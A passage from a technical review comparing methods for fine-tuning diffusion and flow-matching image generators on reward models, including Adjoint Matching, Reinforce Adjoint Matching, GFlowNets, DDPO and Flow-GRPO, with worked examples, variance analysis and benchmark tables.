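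The problem is worst with a deterministic sampler, where each starting noise produces exactly one image. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) show in *Adjoint Matching* that, in this case, the optimum of the penalised objective is the unchanged model.

Uehara and colleagues' method, ELEGANT, learns a new distribution for the starting noise. It first trains a network to predict the eventual reward from the starting noise, using samples from the original model. It then trains a second diffusion process to produce promising starting noise, and finally fine-tunes the generator with the penalty. In the example, the second process would draw from the promising half 69% of the time, and 65% of 69% is the correct 45%. The method requires training an extra network, and running an extra chain for every image.

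Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead choose a sampler that forgets its starting noise. For a flow-matching model, each step is

x_{i−1} = x_i − h_i (2v(x_i) + x_i/(1 − t_i)) + √h_i s_i z, where s_i² = 2t_i/(1 − t_i)

and z is fresh Gaussian noise. Compared with an Euler step, this removes more of the predicted noise and replaces it with new noise. The strength s_i is infinite at t = 1, where the chain begins, and falls to zero at the finished image. In the limit of short steps, the image is independent of x_N, so every starting noise has the same 10% chance of leading to a striking image and training can raise each of them to 45%. For a diffusion model, this schedule is the older DDPM sampler.

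Developers need this memoryless schedule only during training. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a model fine-tuned with it also produces the reward-weighted distribution with other samplers, including the deterministic one, and that no other schedule gives this guarantee. When they trained and sampled a model with a constant noise strength of 1 instead, its average ImageReward score was 0.01, compared with 0.88 for the memoryless schedule. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) derives a version of the training loss for arbitrary schedules, which allows more freedom in sampling but could reintroduce bias.

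### Adjoint Matching step by step

Adjoint Matching turns the penalised objective into a regression problem. In the notation used for Euler chains, one update goes as follows:

1. Sample images from the current model with the memoryless schedule, and keep the latents. This needs no gradients.
2. Compute the reward gradient at each finished image and divide it by β, which gives g_0 = (1/β) ∂r/∂x_0.
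3. Work back towards the noise with g_i = D_iᵀ g_{i−1}, where D_i is the Jacobian of the memoryless step taken with the original model.
4. At each step, set the target velocity to v_original(x_i) − (t_i/(1 − t_i)) g_i and apply a stop-gradient to it.
5. Update the weights to reduce the squared distance between v(x_i) and its target, multiplied by 2(1 − t_i)/t_i.

The backward equation in step 3 has the same form as the one in full backpropagation, but it runs through the original network and only computes targets. The gradient for the weights comes from the regression in step 5. That regression has a separate loss for each sampling step, so the software can process the steps in parallel or a few at a time.

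A one-pixel example shows that the target is right. The original model's pixel follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward equals the pixel's value, and β = 0.5. The reward-weighted distribution is then a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, whereas pure maximisation would push the pixel towards infinity. The backward equation starts from g = 1/0.5 = 2. With very short steps, g is again 2 at t = 0.5. At that time, t/(1 − t) = 1 and the original velocity is 0, so the target velocity is −2. This changes the one-step estimate from x to x + 1, which is exactly the average finished pixel given x under the reward-weighted distribution.

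Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call g_i (which they write with the opposite sign) the lean adjoint because it omits part of the exact gradient. The exact gradient would use the fine-tuned model's Jacobian and include the gradient of the penalties at later steps. These two extra contributions cancel on average at the optimum, so dropping them saves computation without changing the solution. Before training reaches the optimum, however, g_i isn't the true gradient of the objective.

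The published runs depart from the theory. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues used 40 sampling steps but computed the regression loss at only 20 of them, the last ten and a random ten of the other 30, because they found the last quarter of the steps critical for good results. They used slightly more noise near the finished image than the theory prescribes, which made training substantially faster. They added no noise in the final step before scoring, because leftover noise would distort the reward gradient.

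They also capped the loss at each step, because g_i grows roughly exponentially towards the noise and the early steps would otherwise outweigh the late ones. A term above the cap contributes no gradient. Nearly all the terms from the last ten steps were below the cap, but only about a quarter of those from the first ten were. So in practice this method also learns mostly from late steps, even though its theory covers the whole chain.

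### How it compares with DRaFT and ReFL

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned their own text-to-image flow-matching model with ImageReward as the reward, and repeated each run three times. They multiplied the reward by λ = 1/β. Diversity is the average distance between images generated for the same prompt, computed from the features of DreamSim, a network that measures visual similarity. The table gives results for the memoryless sampler without prompt guidance. Times are for two A100 GPUs.

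| Method | Updates | Hours | ImageReward (training reward) | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | | −1.38 | 17.25 | 16.19 | 53.6 |
| ReFL | 6,000 | 48 | 0.69 | 18.68 | 22.24 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.91 | 19.16 | 23.63 | 35.2 |
| DRaFT-1 | 4,000 | 39 | 1.36 | 19.38 | 24.61 | 25.5 |
| DRaFT-40 (whole chain) | 1,500 | 41 | −0.56 | 18.34 | 19.98 | 42.0 |
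| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 1,000 | 43 | 0.55 | 19.29 | 24.12 | 40.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 1,000 | 43 | 0.88 | 19.50 | 24.95 | 34.5 |

DRaFT-1 reached the highest training reward by a wide margin. Adjoint Matching reached similar or slightly higher held-out scores, and its images were much more diverse. The held-out scores are fairly informative because ImageReward has a different backbone from PickScore and HPSv2.

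The short DRaFT-1 run and Adjoint Matching with the smaller β make the most useful comparison, because their training reward and diversity are almost equal. Adjoint Matching scores 0.34 higher on PickScore and 1.32 higher on HPSv2, each a difference of about three to four standard errors. Its advantage therefore isn't just a result of raising the training reward less. However, it took more than four times as long, because each update needs about 156 seconds, compared with 35 for DRaFT-1.

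With a deterministic sampler and no guidance, its HPSv2 lead over the long DRaFT-1 run shrinks to 0.1, which is within the error, but it stays ahead on PickScore and diversity. Prompt guidance widens the HPSv2 lead to 0.9 at a guidance weight of 1 and 2.3 at a weight of 4. With 10 sampling steps instead of the 40 used in training, the two methods differ only in diversity.

Optimising the same penalised objective by ordinary backpropagation through the whole chain worked much worse. After 1,000 updates with the smaller β, the average ImageReward score was still −0.56. This version was unstable at the default learning rate, so it used half that rate, which may partly explain the lower score. Its images were about as diverse as the original model's, as one would expect from a model that had learned little.

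The results of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues depend on training length and learning rate, although they argue that β gives a more principled control over the trade-off than early stopping, which DRaFT-1 relies on. With β = 0.00008, the average reward was 0.30 after 250 updates and 0.88 after 1,000. Raising the learning rate by half, along with a small change to the optimiser's momentum, raised the reward to 1.13 and lowered diversity from 34.5 to 26.7. A run that had already reached its target would not respond like this, so some of the diversity in the table comes from stopping before the target, much as it does for DRaFT-1.

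Picking the best of n images from the original model gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is at most log n. The reward-weighted distribution maximises the penalised objective, so its average reward is at least the best-of-n average minus β log n. For β = 0.00008 and n = 1,000, the subtracted term is only about 0.0006. A developer can use this bound to test a run, since a model whose average reward is below it is still short of the target.

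### GFlowNets

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) train a step-by-step sampler to produce each object with probability proportional to a chosen positive quantity. If that quantity is p_original(x) exp(r(x)/β), the target is the reward-weighted distribution. Training enforces a balance condition requiring the flow of probability forwards along a chain to match the flow backwards from its end. In their 2024 tutorial, Uehara and colleagues show that the usual GFlowNet losses are equivalent to path consistency learning, an existing reinforcement-learning method.

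Li and colleagues describe three versions for diffusion models, DGFS, DAG and ∇-GFlowNet, which all apply the balance condition to single denoising steps. Only ∇-GFlowNet uses the reward's gradient. Balancing single steps requires the developer to estimate how much probability should flow through each partly denoised image. Nobody can compute this exactly, and the errors can build up over a long chain.

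Li and colleagues' own method, TMPO, avoids the estimate by comparing complete chains for the same prompt. It uses only the value of the reward and makes the chains' relative probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). Because this omits the factor p_original, TMPO spreads probability over high-reward images without explicitly favouring those the original model was more likely to generate.

### Reaching the target without reward gradients

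Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026) keep Adjoint Matching's regression in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (RAM) but remove both the reward gradient and the backward equation. Their starting point is that the optimum changes how likely each finished image is, but not how a given image relates to its noisy versions. Training can therefore sample an image with any sampler, score it, and add noise to it directly, as in pre-training. The target velocity at the noisy image x_i is

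v_original(x_i) + (r/β) ((ε − x_0) − v(x_i))

Here ε − x_0 is the velocity that leads to this image, and v(x_i) is the model's current prediction, which averages over all the images that x_i could still become. A positive reward moves the target towards the sampled image, and a negative one moves it away. Each image only has to be sampled and scored once, and can supply many training examples at different noise levels.

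RAM only approximates the reward-weighted distribution, because it drops the term for how the penalty at later steps depends on x_i. The approximation is exact for a Gaussian model with a linear reward, as in the one-pixel example. For other models and rewards, it is accurate when r/β is small and gets less reliable as r/β grows, which is when accuracy matters most. Bergmeister and colleagues considered several ways to keep the dropped term, but at the scale of image generation these were either too noisy or required the backward equation again.

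On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, RAM needed 50 times fewer updates than Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method, to reach Flow-GRPO's best score for composition. It needed 48 times fewer for text rendering and 34 times fewer for PickScore. RAM also reached higher rewards than Flow-GRPO, and Bergmeister and colleagues report no visible loss of quality. They credit the inclusion of the original model's velocity in the target, which keeps pulling the generator back towards the original model. Neither method uses reward gradients, so these speed-ups don't show that the gradient is useless when it is available.

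### Whether the gradient can shift probability between kinds of image

Reward guidance aims at the same distribution without training, by adding a reward gradient to each step of the original model's sampler. The correct gradient at a noisy image comes from the average of exp(r/β) over all the finished images it could lead to. Practical methods estimate this average from very few images, often just one. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, work out the effect of this approximation in cases that can be solved exactly.

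For an original distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward −(x − 3)² with β = 1, the reward-weighted distribution has mean 2 and variance 0.33. According to their formulas, guidance with a one-image estimate gives mean 3.23 and variance 0.14. The mean is past the reward's maximum at 3, and the variance is less than half of what it should be. The reward is a simple quadratic with no errors to exploit, so this isn't reward exploitation, although it looks similar. Using more images in the estimate reduces the bias very slowly. They derive a formula for weakening the guidance at noisy steps, which removes the bias completely in this case and reduced exploitation in their experiments with FLUX.1.

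They also find that such guidance can't change the balance between well-separated kinds of image. In their example, the original images are split evenly between two groups, and the reward is constant within each. The weighted distribution strongly favours the higher-reward group, but guidance leaves the split at 50%, however many images it uses for the estimate. Picking the best of n guided samples raises the higher-reward group's share to 1 − 2^(−n).

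These results concern guidance. Adjoint Matching avoids the bias from one-image estimates because its regression averages over many samples, but it partly shares the difficulty in choosing between kinds of images. In the example with ordinary and striking images, the reward is exactly 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero at every image. Adjoint Matching would set every target to the original velocity and leave the shares at 90% and 10%. Its theory assumes a smooth reward, which learned scorers usually provide. But even then, if few images fall between the two kinds, the signal for moving probability from one to the other comes almost entirely from those few and is very noisy. RAM would not have this problem, because it uses the scores themselves.

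### The reward model's errors remain in the target

A method that reached the reward-weighted distribution exactly would still favour images that the reward model overrates, because exp(r/β) raises the probability of a high-scoring image whether or not the score is deserved. Suppose the original model also makes a broken kind of image once in a million samples, and the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 5. With β = 0.5, its weight is 0.000001 × e^10 = 0.022, and its share of samples rises to about 1.3%. With β = 0.25, its weight is 485 and its share is nearly 99%. The original model's low probability for broken images helps keep them rare, but a high enough score or a small enough β outweighs it.

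Uehara and colleagues measured this effect on a task where the true reward is known. The generator produced eight-letter DNA sequences, and the reward was how strongly each one binds to a human protein. Training used a network's predictions of binding strength, while the evaluation also used the real measurements.

| Method | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
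| Truncated backpropagation | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random truncation | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT, β = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The penalty lowered the predicted reward by 0.01 and raised the true reward by 0.12. Without it, the generator collapsed completely and produced the same sequence every time. Truncation, whether fixed or random, barely helped. Even with the penalty, ELEGANT's predicted reward was still 0.11 above the true reward, nearly half of the original gap of 0.24. A larger β should narrow the gap further, but it would also limit genuine improvements, and developers of image generators have no true reward to use in choosing β.

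## Choosing between reward gradients and policy gradients

Some rewards match what a developer wants much more closely than a learned scorer does. For example, a program can count the objects in an image or compare the lettering on a sign with the requested words. But these checks usually have no useful gradient, so training on them requires a method that uses only the reward's value. Policy gradients are the main family of such methods, and they also work with differentiable rewards.

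### Two estimates of the same quantity

Both approaches estimate the derivative of the average reward J with respect to the weights. Direct reward backpropagation treats the image as a function of the weights and the noise, and differentiates that function:

∂J/∂θ = E[ (∂x_0/∂θ)ᵀ ∂r/∂x_0 ]

A policy gradient differentiates the probability of the image instead. The average reward is the integral of p(x) r(x) over all images x, and only p depends on the weights. Because ∂p/∂θ = p ∂log p/∂θ, the derivative is

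∂J/∂θ = E[ r(x_0) ∂log p/∂θ ]

The reward appears here only as a number, so it can come from any program or person.

Nobody can compute p for a finished image, but a sampler that adds noise makes every step a Gaussian with a known density. Write one step as x_{i−1} = μ_i + q_i z_i, where μ_i is the mean that the network computes, q_i is the strength of the added noise and z_i is fresh Gaussian noise. The estimate from one chain is then

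r(x_0) Σ (∂μ_i/∂θ)ᵀ z_i / q_i

At each step, noise pushes the latent in a random direction. The policy gradient update moves the step's mean in that direction if the finished image's score is positive, and the opposite way if it is negative. Each derivative holds x_i fixed, so the update doesn't contain the Jacobian products that make the full reward gradient explode.

### How much noisier the policy gradient is

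Suppose a generator outputs x_0 = θ + z, where θ contains d adjustable numbers and z is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each coordinate. Let the reward be linear, r = a·x_0, where a has length 1, and start at θ = 0. The direct gradient equals a for every sample, so it is exact. The policy-gradient estimate is (a·z) z, which equals a only on average. With d = 1 and a = 1, the estimate is z², which is 0.25 for z = 0.5 and 4 for z = −2.

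The total variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient, E[(a·z)² ‖z‖²] − 1. If we rotate the axes so that a lies along the first one, the expectation is E[z_1⁴] + (d − 1) E[z_1²] E[z_2²] = 3 + (d − 1) = d + 2. The total variance is therefore d + 1, or 16,385 for a 64 × 64 × 4 latent. The true gradient has length 1, so a typical error is 128 times as long as the gradient.

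Averaging over n images divides the variance by n. A batch of 256 reduces it to 64, so the error is still eight times as long as the gradient.

If the average reward is m instead of 0, the variance rises by m²d, which for m = 10 is another 1.6 million. Subtracting the average from every reward, as a baseline, removes this term without changing the estimate's average. No constant baseline can bring the variance below d + 1.

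Scores also vary because of the starting noise and the noise at other steps. If these sources give the scores a variance of V, they add Vd/q² to the variance of the policy gradient estimate for a step with noise strength q. A sampler that adds very little noise therefore gives a very poor estimate.

Shared weights greatly reduce the variance of the policy gradient. If the weights can shift the image in only k independent directions, and a lies within them, the developer needs the gradient in only those directions and the variance is k + 1. With k = 8, the variance is 9 regardless of image size. Nobody knows k for a real network, but its weights serve every prompt and every step, so useful changes recur from image to image while much of the noise averages out. This is probably why measured speed differences are between about 25 and 200 times, far below 16,000.

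The direct gradient is also imperfect outside this example. It varies between images, it can explode over a long sampling chain, and truncating it introduces a bias that larger batches don't remove.

### DDPO

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) applies the policy gradient to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a method called DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). In each iteration, DDPO generates 256 images with 50 sampling steps and scores them. It subtracts a running average of the scores for the same prompt and divides by the running standard deviation, which gives each image an advantage A. It then splits the images into four batches of 64 and updates the weights after each batch.

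From the second update on, the images come from slightly outdated weights. DDPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a step's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that generated it. The correction is unreliable when the two sets of weights differ a lot, so the method maximises a clipped objective:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, the objective stops rising once ρ passes 1.2, so that step no longer contributes a gradient. For an image with A = −1, the gradient is zero once ρ falls below 0.8. Black and colleagues needed a very small ε of 0.0001. The clipped version did slightly better than making a single update per 256 images, probably because it updates the weights more often.

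They also found that training has to include the guided prediction. When they trained a simpler reward-weighted method on only the prediction made with the prompt, image quality fell rapidly after the first round. They suspect that each update left the guidance weight badly matched to the model.

### Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

A flow-matching sampler normally adds no noise, so its steps have no density to differentiate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replace the Euler step with

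x_{i−1} = x_i − h_i [ v + (s_i²/(2t_i)) (x_i + (1 − t_i) v) ] + √h_i s_i z, where s_i = a √(t_i/(1 − t_i))

The term x_i + (1 − t_i) v is the network's estimate of the noise in x_i. The step removes some extra predicted noise and replaces it with fresh noise, which for short steps leaves the distribution of latents at each time unchanged. Setting a = 0 gives the Euler step, and a = √2 gives the memoryless schedule of Adjoint Matching. Flow-GRPO uses a = 0.7, which has about a quarter of the memoryless schedule's noise variance. With a = 0.1 the reward rose slowly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, and the Vd/q² term supports that explanation. With far too much noise, the images broke down and training failed.

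GRPO (group relative policy optimization) comes from language-model training. PPO, the older method it simplifies, trains an extra network to predict the baseline, and GRPO uses the average score of a group of samples instead, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* explains. Flow-GRPO generates 24 images for each prompt and computes

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Four images with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Each image's advantage applies to every step of its denoising chain. The objective also includes DDPO's clipped ratio and a KL penalty for diverging from the original model.

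According to *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025), DanceGRPO also makes the flow sampler random and applies the group-relative objective to its steps. MixGRPO saves computation by adding noise at only some of those steps.

Policy gradients can work with rough images during training. Flow-GRPO samples with 10 steps in training and 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times as fast with no loss of final reward. The 10-step images have colour drift and blurred detail, but they all share these faults, and the method only needs their relative quality within a group. Cutting the steps to five gave no consistent further gain.

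### What a policy-gradient update costs

A policy gradient avoids backpropagation through the reward model, the decoder and the links between steps, but it still requires backpropagation through the generator at every step it trains. *JAGG* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these backward passes are the most compute-intensive part of GRPO training for image models.

For each image, DDPO makes 50 forward passes to sample, then 50 forward and 50 backward passes to train. DRaFT-1 also samples with 50 forward passes but needs only one backward pass to train. If a backward pass takes as much computation as one to two forward passes, DDPO needs about three to four times as much generator computation per image. DDPO can train on the denoising steps one at a time, so its memory use need not grow with the length of the chain, but checkpointing gives direct gradients the same advantage.

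JAGG runs the backward pass only at the first and last of several consecutive steps and approximates the derivatives in between by interpolation, which reduces four backward passes to two. The approximation is best at high noise, so Ding and colleagues use it for the first 60% of the chain on FLUX and Qwen-Image.

### The speed comparisons

Clark and colleagues measured their speedup of more than 200 times by training on the aesthetic predictor with 45 animal prompts. Kevin Black, DDPO's first author, reran the DDPO baseline for them because a bug had affected the published results. The rerun reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after evaluating 50,000 images. A direct method 200 times as fast would reach that score after about 250 images.

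This baseline is fair. But the aesthetic predictor is easy to exploit, and Clark and colleagues did not compare the methods' images at equal scores, so the experiment shows only how quickly each method can raise the score.

Prabhudesai and colleagues timed AlignProp and DDPO on the same four A100 GPUs. AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score of 28, and DDPO took about 23 hours. They report a 25-fold speed-up, although the ratio of these times is nearly 29. The target was modest, since the original model already scored 27.4 and AlignProp later reached 33.0.

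The paper reran DDPO with its official code and used the same batch size for both methods. The size chosen still affects the comparison, because a policy gradient is noisier and so gains more from a large batch.

AlignProp's human study suggests that the DDPO baseline had learned little. Raters preferred AlignProp's images for quality 82.4% of the time over DDPO's and 79.2% of the time over the unchanged model's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DDPO would win about 45% of quality comparisons with the unchanged model, which is hardly distinguishable from 50% with 500 responses per comparison. The rewards after 100 epochs also differed greatly, at 33.0 for AlignProp and 28.7 for DDPO.

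Liang and colleagues compared LeapAlign with GRPO methods on FLUX.1-dev. The first three score columns give scores for models trained for general preference, and the GenEval columns give scores for separate runs on GenEval-style prompts.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 | ImageReward | GenEval | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.308 | 13.50 | 1.05 | 65.4 | 66.9 | 19.5 |
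| MixGRPO | 0.369 | 14.75 | 1.62 | 72.3 | 80.0 | 24.3 |
| ReFL | 0.385 | 15.51 | 1.35 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 26.8 |
| LeapAlign | 0.409 | 15.77 | 1.51 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 30.3 |

Liang and colleagues used the developers' released checkpoints of DanceGRPO and MixGRPO for the preference scores. DanceGRPO scored 14.83 on HPSv3, close to MixGRPO. MixGRPO's ImageReward score is not a held-out result, because ImageReward was one of its training rewards. For GenEval, Liang and colleagues ran the official GRPO code themselves, with the recommended settings and HPSv2.1 as the only reward.

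All methods got the same number of updates, which favors direct gradients because policy gradients usually need more updates to overcome their noise. Even so, MixGRPO beat ReFL on GenEval and had the best counting score by a wide margin. With HPSv2.1 as the reward for both, the direct gradient had no general advantage in composition. The compute per update differs between methods, however, and there is no comparison of GPU-hours.

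None of these experiments shows that equal reward means equal quality. Zhang and colleagues' study on Stable Diffusion 2 comes closest, but only its policy-gradient run used an extra loss to protect quality. *Flow-GRPO* beats fine-tuning on the best samples, reward-weighted fine-tuning and training on preference pairs, but the paper does not compare it with any method that uses the reward's gradient.

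### Rewards that count, read and check

Flow-GRPO's counting reward is 1 − |n − n*|/n*, where a detector finds n objects and the prompt asks for n*. An image with three giraffes scores 0.75 if the prompt asks for four. A slight change to the pixels leaves the count at three, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The score jumps to 1 when the detector finds a fourth giraffe. The reward for lettering is 1 minus the number of wrong characters divided by the length of the text, with a minimum of zero. A sign that says "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" scores 0.75.

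A policy gradient can use these rewards because different samples get different scores. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each reward, using LoRA weights and 24 A800 GPUs. They checked the results with DeQA, which rates technical image quality, and with ImageReward on separate prompts.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
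| No fine-tuning | | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval rules | No | GenEval 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval rules | Yes | GenEval 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | Text 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | Text 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

The penalty preserved quality at the same task score, although training took longer. This is evidence against the suggestion from the *Explicit Critic Guidance* experiments that a penalty only delays exploitation. The rewards here don't measure how the image looks, so the model can satisfy them fully while staying close to its original style. When PickScore was the reward, removing the penalty didn't lower DeQA but made different seeds produce nearly identical images.

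These results are the best argument for policy gradients. Flow-GRPO raised the position score from 0.24 to 0.99, while LeapAlign, trained on the same kinds of prompts with HPSv2.1, raised FLUX.1-dev's from 0.195 to 0.303. The generators differ, but a gap this large almost certainly comes from the reward. Policy gradients gave a noisy estimate of the right gradient, but this was far more useful than an accurate gradient from a scorer that barely measures position.

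GenEval's own checker supplied the training reward, so the 0.95 is not an independent result. But the improvement carried over to T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations. Its score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54. Training on counts of two to four objects also raised accuracy on counts of five and six from 0.13 to 0.48.

### When selection would do as well

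Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, asked how much of this the original model could already do given several attempts. They generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts and applied a stricter rule that requires the object count to match exactly.

For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, one image from the Flow-GRPO model was as likely to be correct as the best of 4 to 10 images from the original. The original model could already solve nearly all of these prompts within 32 attempts, so training mainly made it succeed more often. Using the same checker to pick the best of eight original images recovered 90% of the gain on the five skills other than spatial relations. A developer who needs only a few images can therefore skip training and pick the best of several images from the original model.

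On spatial relations, by contrast, the success rate per image rose from 16% to 94%, and the best of 128 images from the original model did not match a single image from the trained model. On the 31 relation prompts that the original model never solved in 32 attempts, the trained model succeeded 93% of the time.

This is surprising, because a group-relative update provides no signal about an all-or-nothing criterion when every image in the group fails. If a fraction p of images succeed, a group of 24 contains no success with probability (1 − p)^24, which is 1.5% for p = 0.16 but 79% for p = 0.01. Zhang and Liu argue that the shared weights make up for this, because the original model fails on many relation prompts for the same reason, so training on prompts where it sometimes succeeds also fixes those where it never did. Black and colleagues saw the same effect with "a dolphin riding a bike",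 which their original model never drew correctly.

This help does not extend to failures specific to one word. Given the prompt "a purple bear", the original model draws a toy, which GenEval's detector counts as a teddy bear. The Flow-GRPO model kept drawing the toy, while a version trained without the KL penalty switched to drawing the animal.

A developer should check how many training groups contain both good and bad images. If nearly all the images for a prompt fail, using easier prompts of the same type or giving partial credit will help more than training for longer.

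### Large judges

A vision-language model can be used to score images on qualities that no simple rule covers. Black and colleagues used one such model, LLaVA, to describe each image, then scored how well the description covered the prompt. Training made the images match their prompts much better, but nearly all became more cartoon-like. LLaVA generates its description by choosing discrete tokens, so the reward's gradient can't pass back through the description to the image.

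A judge that outputs a number or the probability of an answer has a gradient. HPSv3 and the reward in *Diffusion-DRF* work this way. But to use the gradient, the developer needs the judge's weights and enough memory for its activations. With a policy gradient, the judge can run on other machines or behind a company's API. Black and colleagues, for example, ran LLaVA on a separate machine with eight GPUs.

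Fine-tuning can exploit a reward model even without using its gradient. When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, a model trained with DDPO learned to write the number in the image. LLaVA, which was used to compute the reward, labeled an image of eight turtles with the garbled text "sixx ttutttas" as showing six.

### Making a reward differentiable

Clark and colleagues argue that many rewards are differentiable or have a differentiable approximation, and that reinforcement learning discards useful information in those cases. Black and colleagues had trained a generator to make images with small JPEG file sizes, a reward that can't be differentiated through ordinary JPEG software. Clark and colleagues wrote differentiable versions of JPEG compression and decompression in a deep-learning library, then trained a generator to minimise the squared difference between each image and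 its decompressed copy. The resulting images had plain backgrounds and simple shapes, as intended.

An image's JPEG reconstruction error usually rises and falls with its file size, because JPEG discards fine detail. But the two can differ, so a developer with a strict size limit should measure the files.

Detector scores can similarly replace checks on objects. Clark and colleagues based a reward on the OWL-ViT detector's scores and the areas of its bounding boxes, and used it to remove people from market scenes and add strawberries to bowls of fruit. Prabhudesai and colleagues removed books by rewarding low confidence that a book was present.

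This approach works better for detecting whether an object is present or absent than for counting objects. A natural soft count is the sum of the detector's confidences, but eight doubtful shapes with a confidence of 0.5 each give the same total as four objects with a confidence of 1. Gradient training could well lead the generator to produce the doubtful shapes, so developers should check the results with the original counting rule.

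A learned surrogate is a new differentiable network trained to imitate the reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained one for JPEG compression by fine-tuning CLIP on the compression reward. *DOLLAR* (2024), which trains few-step video generators, fits a reward model that works directly on latents and can imitate a scorer such as PickScore. Its DDPO baseline tracked gradients for at most two steps to save memory. A policy gradient can process steps separately, so this limit may have weakened the baseline unnecessarily.

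A surrogate adds its own errors to those of the reward. It is trained on images generated so far, but fine-tuning moves the generator towards images where the surrogate has no data. If the reward changes in jumps, as a count does, the surrogate's slope between the jumps comes from the network, not the reward. The developer should keep computing the real reward on new samples and refit the surrogate to them. If the surrogate's score rises while the real reward doesn't, fine-tuning is exploiting the surrogate's errors.

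### Methods between the two

Several recent methods use only reward values but get more information from them than an ordinary policy gradient does. *DiffusionRVGE* (Wang and Pang, 2026) describes one such method, finite-difference flow optimisation (FDFO), which compares pairs of images and uses the difference in their rewards to update the velocity. The update favours the direction that leads to the higher-scoring image.

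DiffusionRVGE fits a slope to a whole group of images at once. For each image, it takes the difference d_j from a central image and the corresponding difference b_j in reward, and finds the vector u that minimises

Σ (d_j·u − b_j)² + λ‖u‖²

after dividing each d_j and b_j by the length of d_j. The λ term keeps u from becoming too large when there are few images. Training then changes the velocity so that the sampler moves towards u. The method needs neither the reward's gradient nor a backward pass through the chain.

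Suppose images have two pixels and the true slope of the reward is (0.2, 0.2). Two images differ from the centre by (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their rewards differ from the centre's by 0.2 and 0.28. Without the λ term, the regression recovers (0.2, 0.2) exactly. Averaging b_j d_j instead gives (0.184, 0.112). The first component is larger only because the two differences, taken together, vary more in the first pixel than in the second.

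Comparing finished images also reduces the number of dimensions. In a simplified model with n independent comparisons, Wang and Pang show that the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients averages n/d for d-dimensional noisy latents, but n/k for clean images that vary in only k directions. With n = 23, d = 16,384 and, say, k = 100, the typical cosines are 0.04 and 0.48.

DiffusionRVGE samples images differently depending on the reward. For a smooth scorer such as PickScore, it compares images that differ slightly. For GenEval, it compares images generated from 24 different starting noises, because small changes would leave most scores the same.

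With DiffusionRVGE, one Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model trained on five rewards reached 0.94 on GenEval, 0.92 on text accuracy and 23.82 on PickScore in 404 GPU-hours. Wang and Pang estimate that DiffusionNFT, which learns from contrasts between good and bad samples, needed at least 2,000 GPU-hours for its comparable model. In their single-reward runs on identical hardware, DiffusionRVGE was 2.1 to 6.7 times as fast. They ran the baselines themselves and included FDFO only in the PickScore comparison because it does not cover the discrete rewards.

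Another way to reduce noise is to hold more sources of randomness fixed. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a deterministic sampler to generate two samples from the same prompt and starting noise. The samples differ only in which parts of the image the network's attention layers can use at a few early steps. Any difference in reward therefore comes from that choice, which removes much of the unrelated variation that V stands for. On a video generator, training took 24.1 GPU-hours, compared with 75.4 for Flow-GRPO and 102.3 for DanceGRPO, and the resulting model had the best overall score of the models tested.

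Reinforce Adjoint Matching also uses only reward values, and it needed up to 50 times fewer updates than Flow-GRPO. The old speed ratios for DDPO are therefore a poor guide to the speed of the best gradient-free methods of 2026, but none of these experiments tested direct reward backpropagation under the same conditions.

A developer can also combine the two kinds of gradient. Shen, Yang and colleagues mention a scheme for few-step generators that uses GRPO for the intermediate steps and backpropagates the reward through the last one. Both gradients are with respect to the same weights, so a developer could also add a direct gradient from a preference scorer to a policy gradient from a counting rule. The sampler would have to add noise for the policy gradient, and the two gradients would need separate scaling because their sizes and variances differ.

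### What companies are developing

Companies with their own commercial generators work on both approaches, so neither has displaced the other in industrial research. ByteDance's Seed group co-wrote *LeapAlign*, which backpropagates the reward, and other ByteDance researchers co-wrote *Routing Policy Optimization*. Researchers at Kuaishou, which makes the video generator Kling, contributed to *Flow-GRPO* and *JAGG*. These papers are weak evidence of how the companies train their products, because a company may publish methods that its product teams never adopt.

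### Which method to start with

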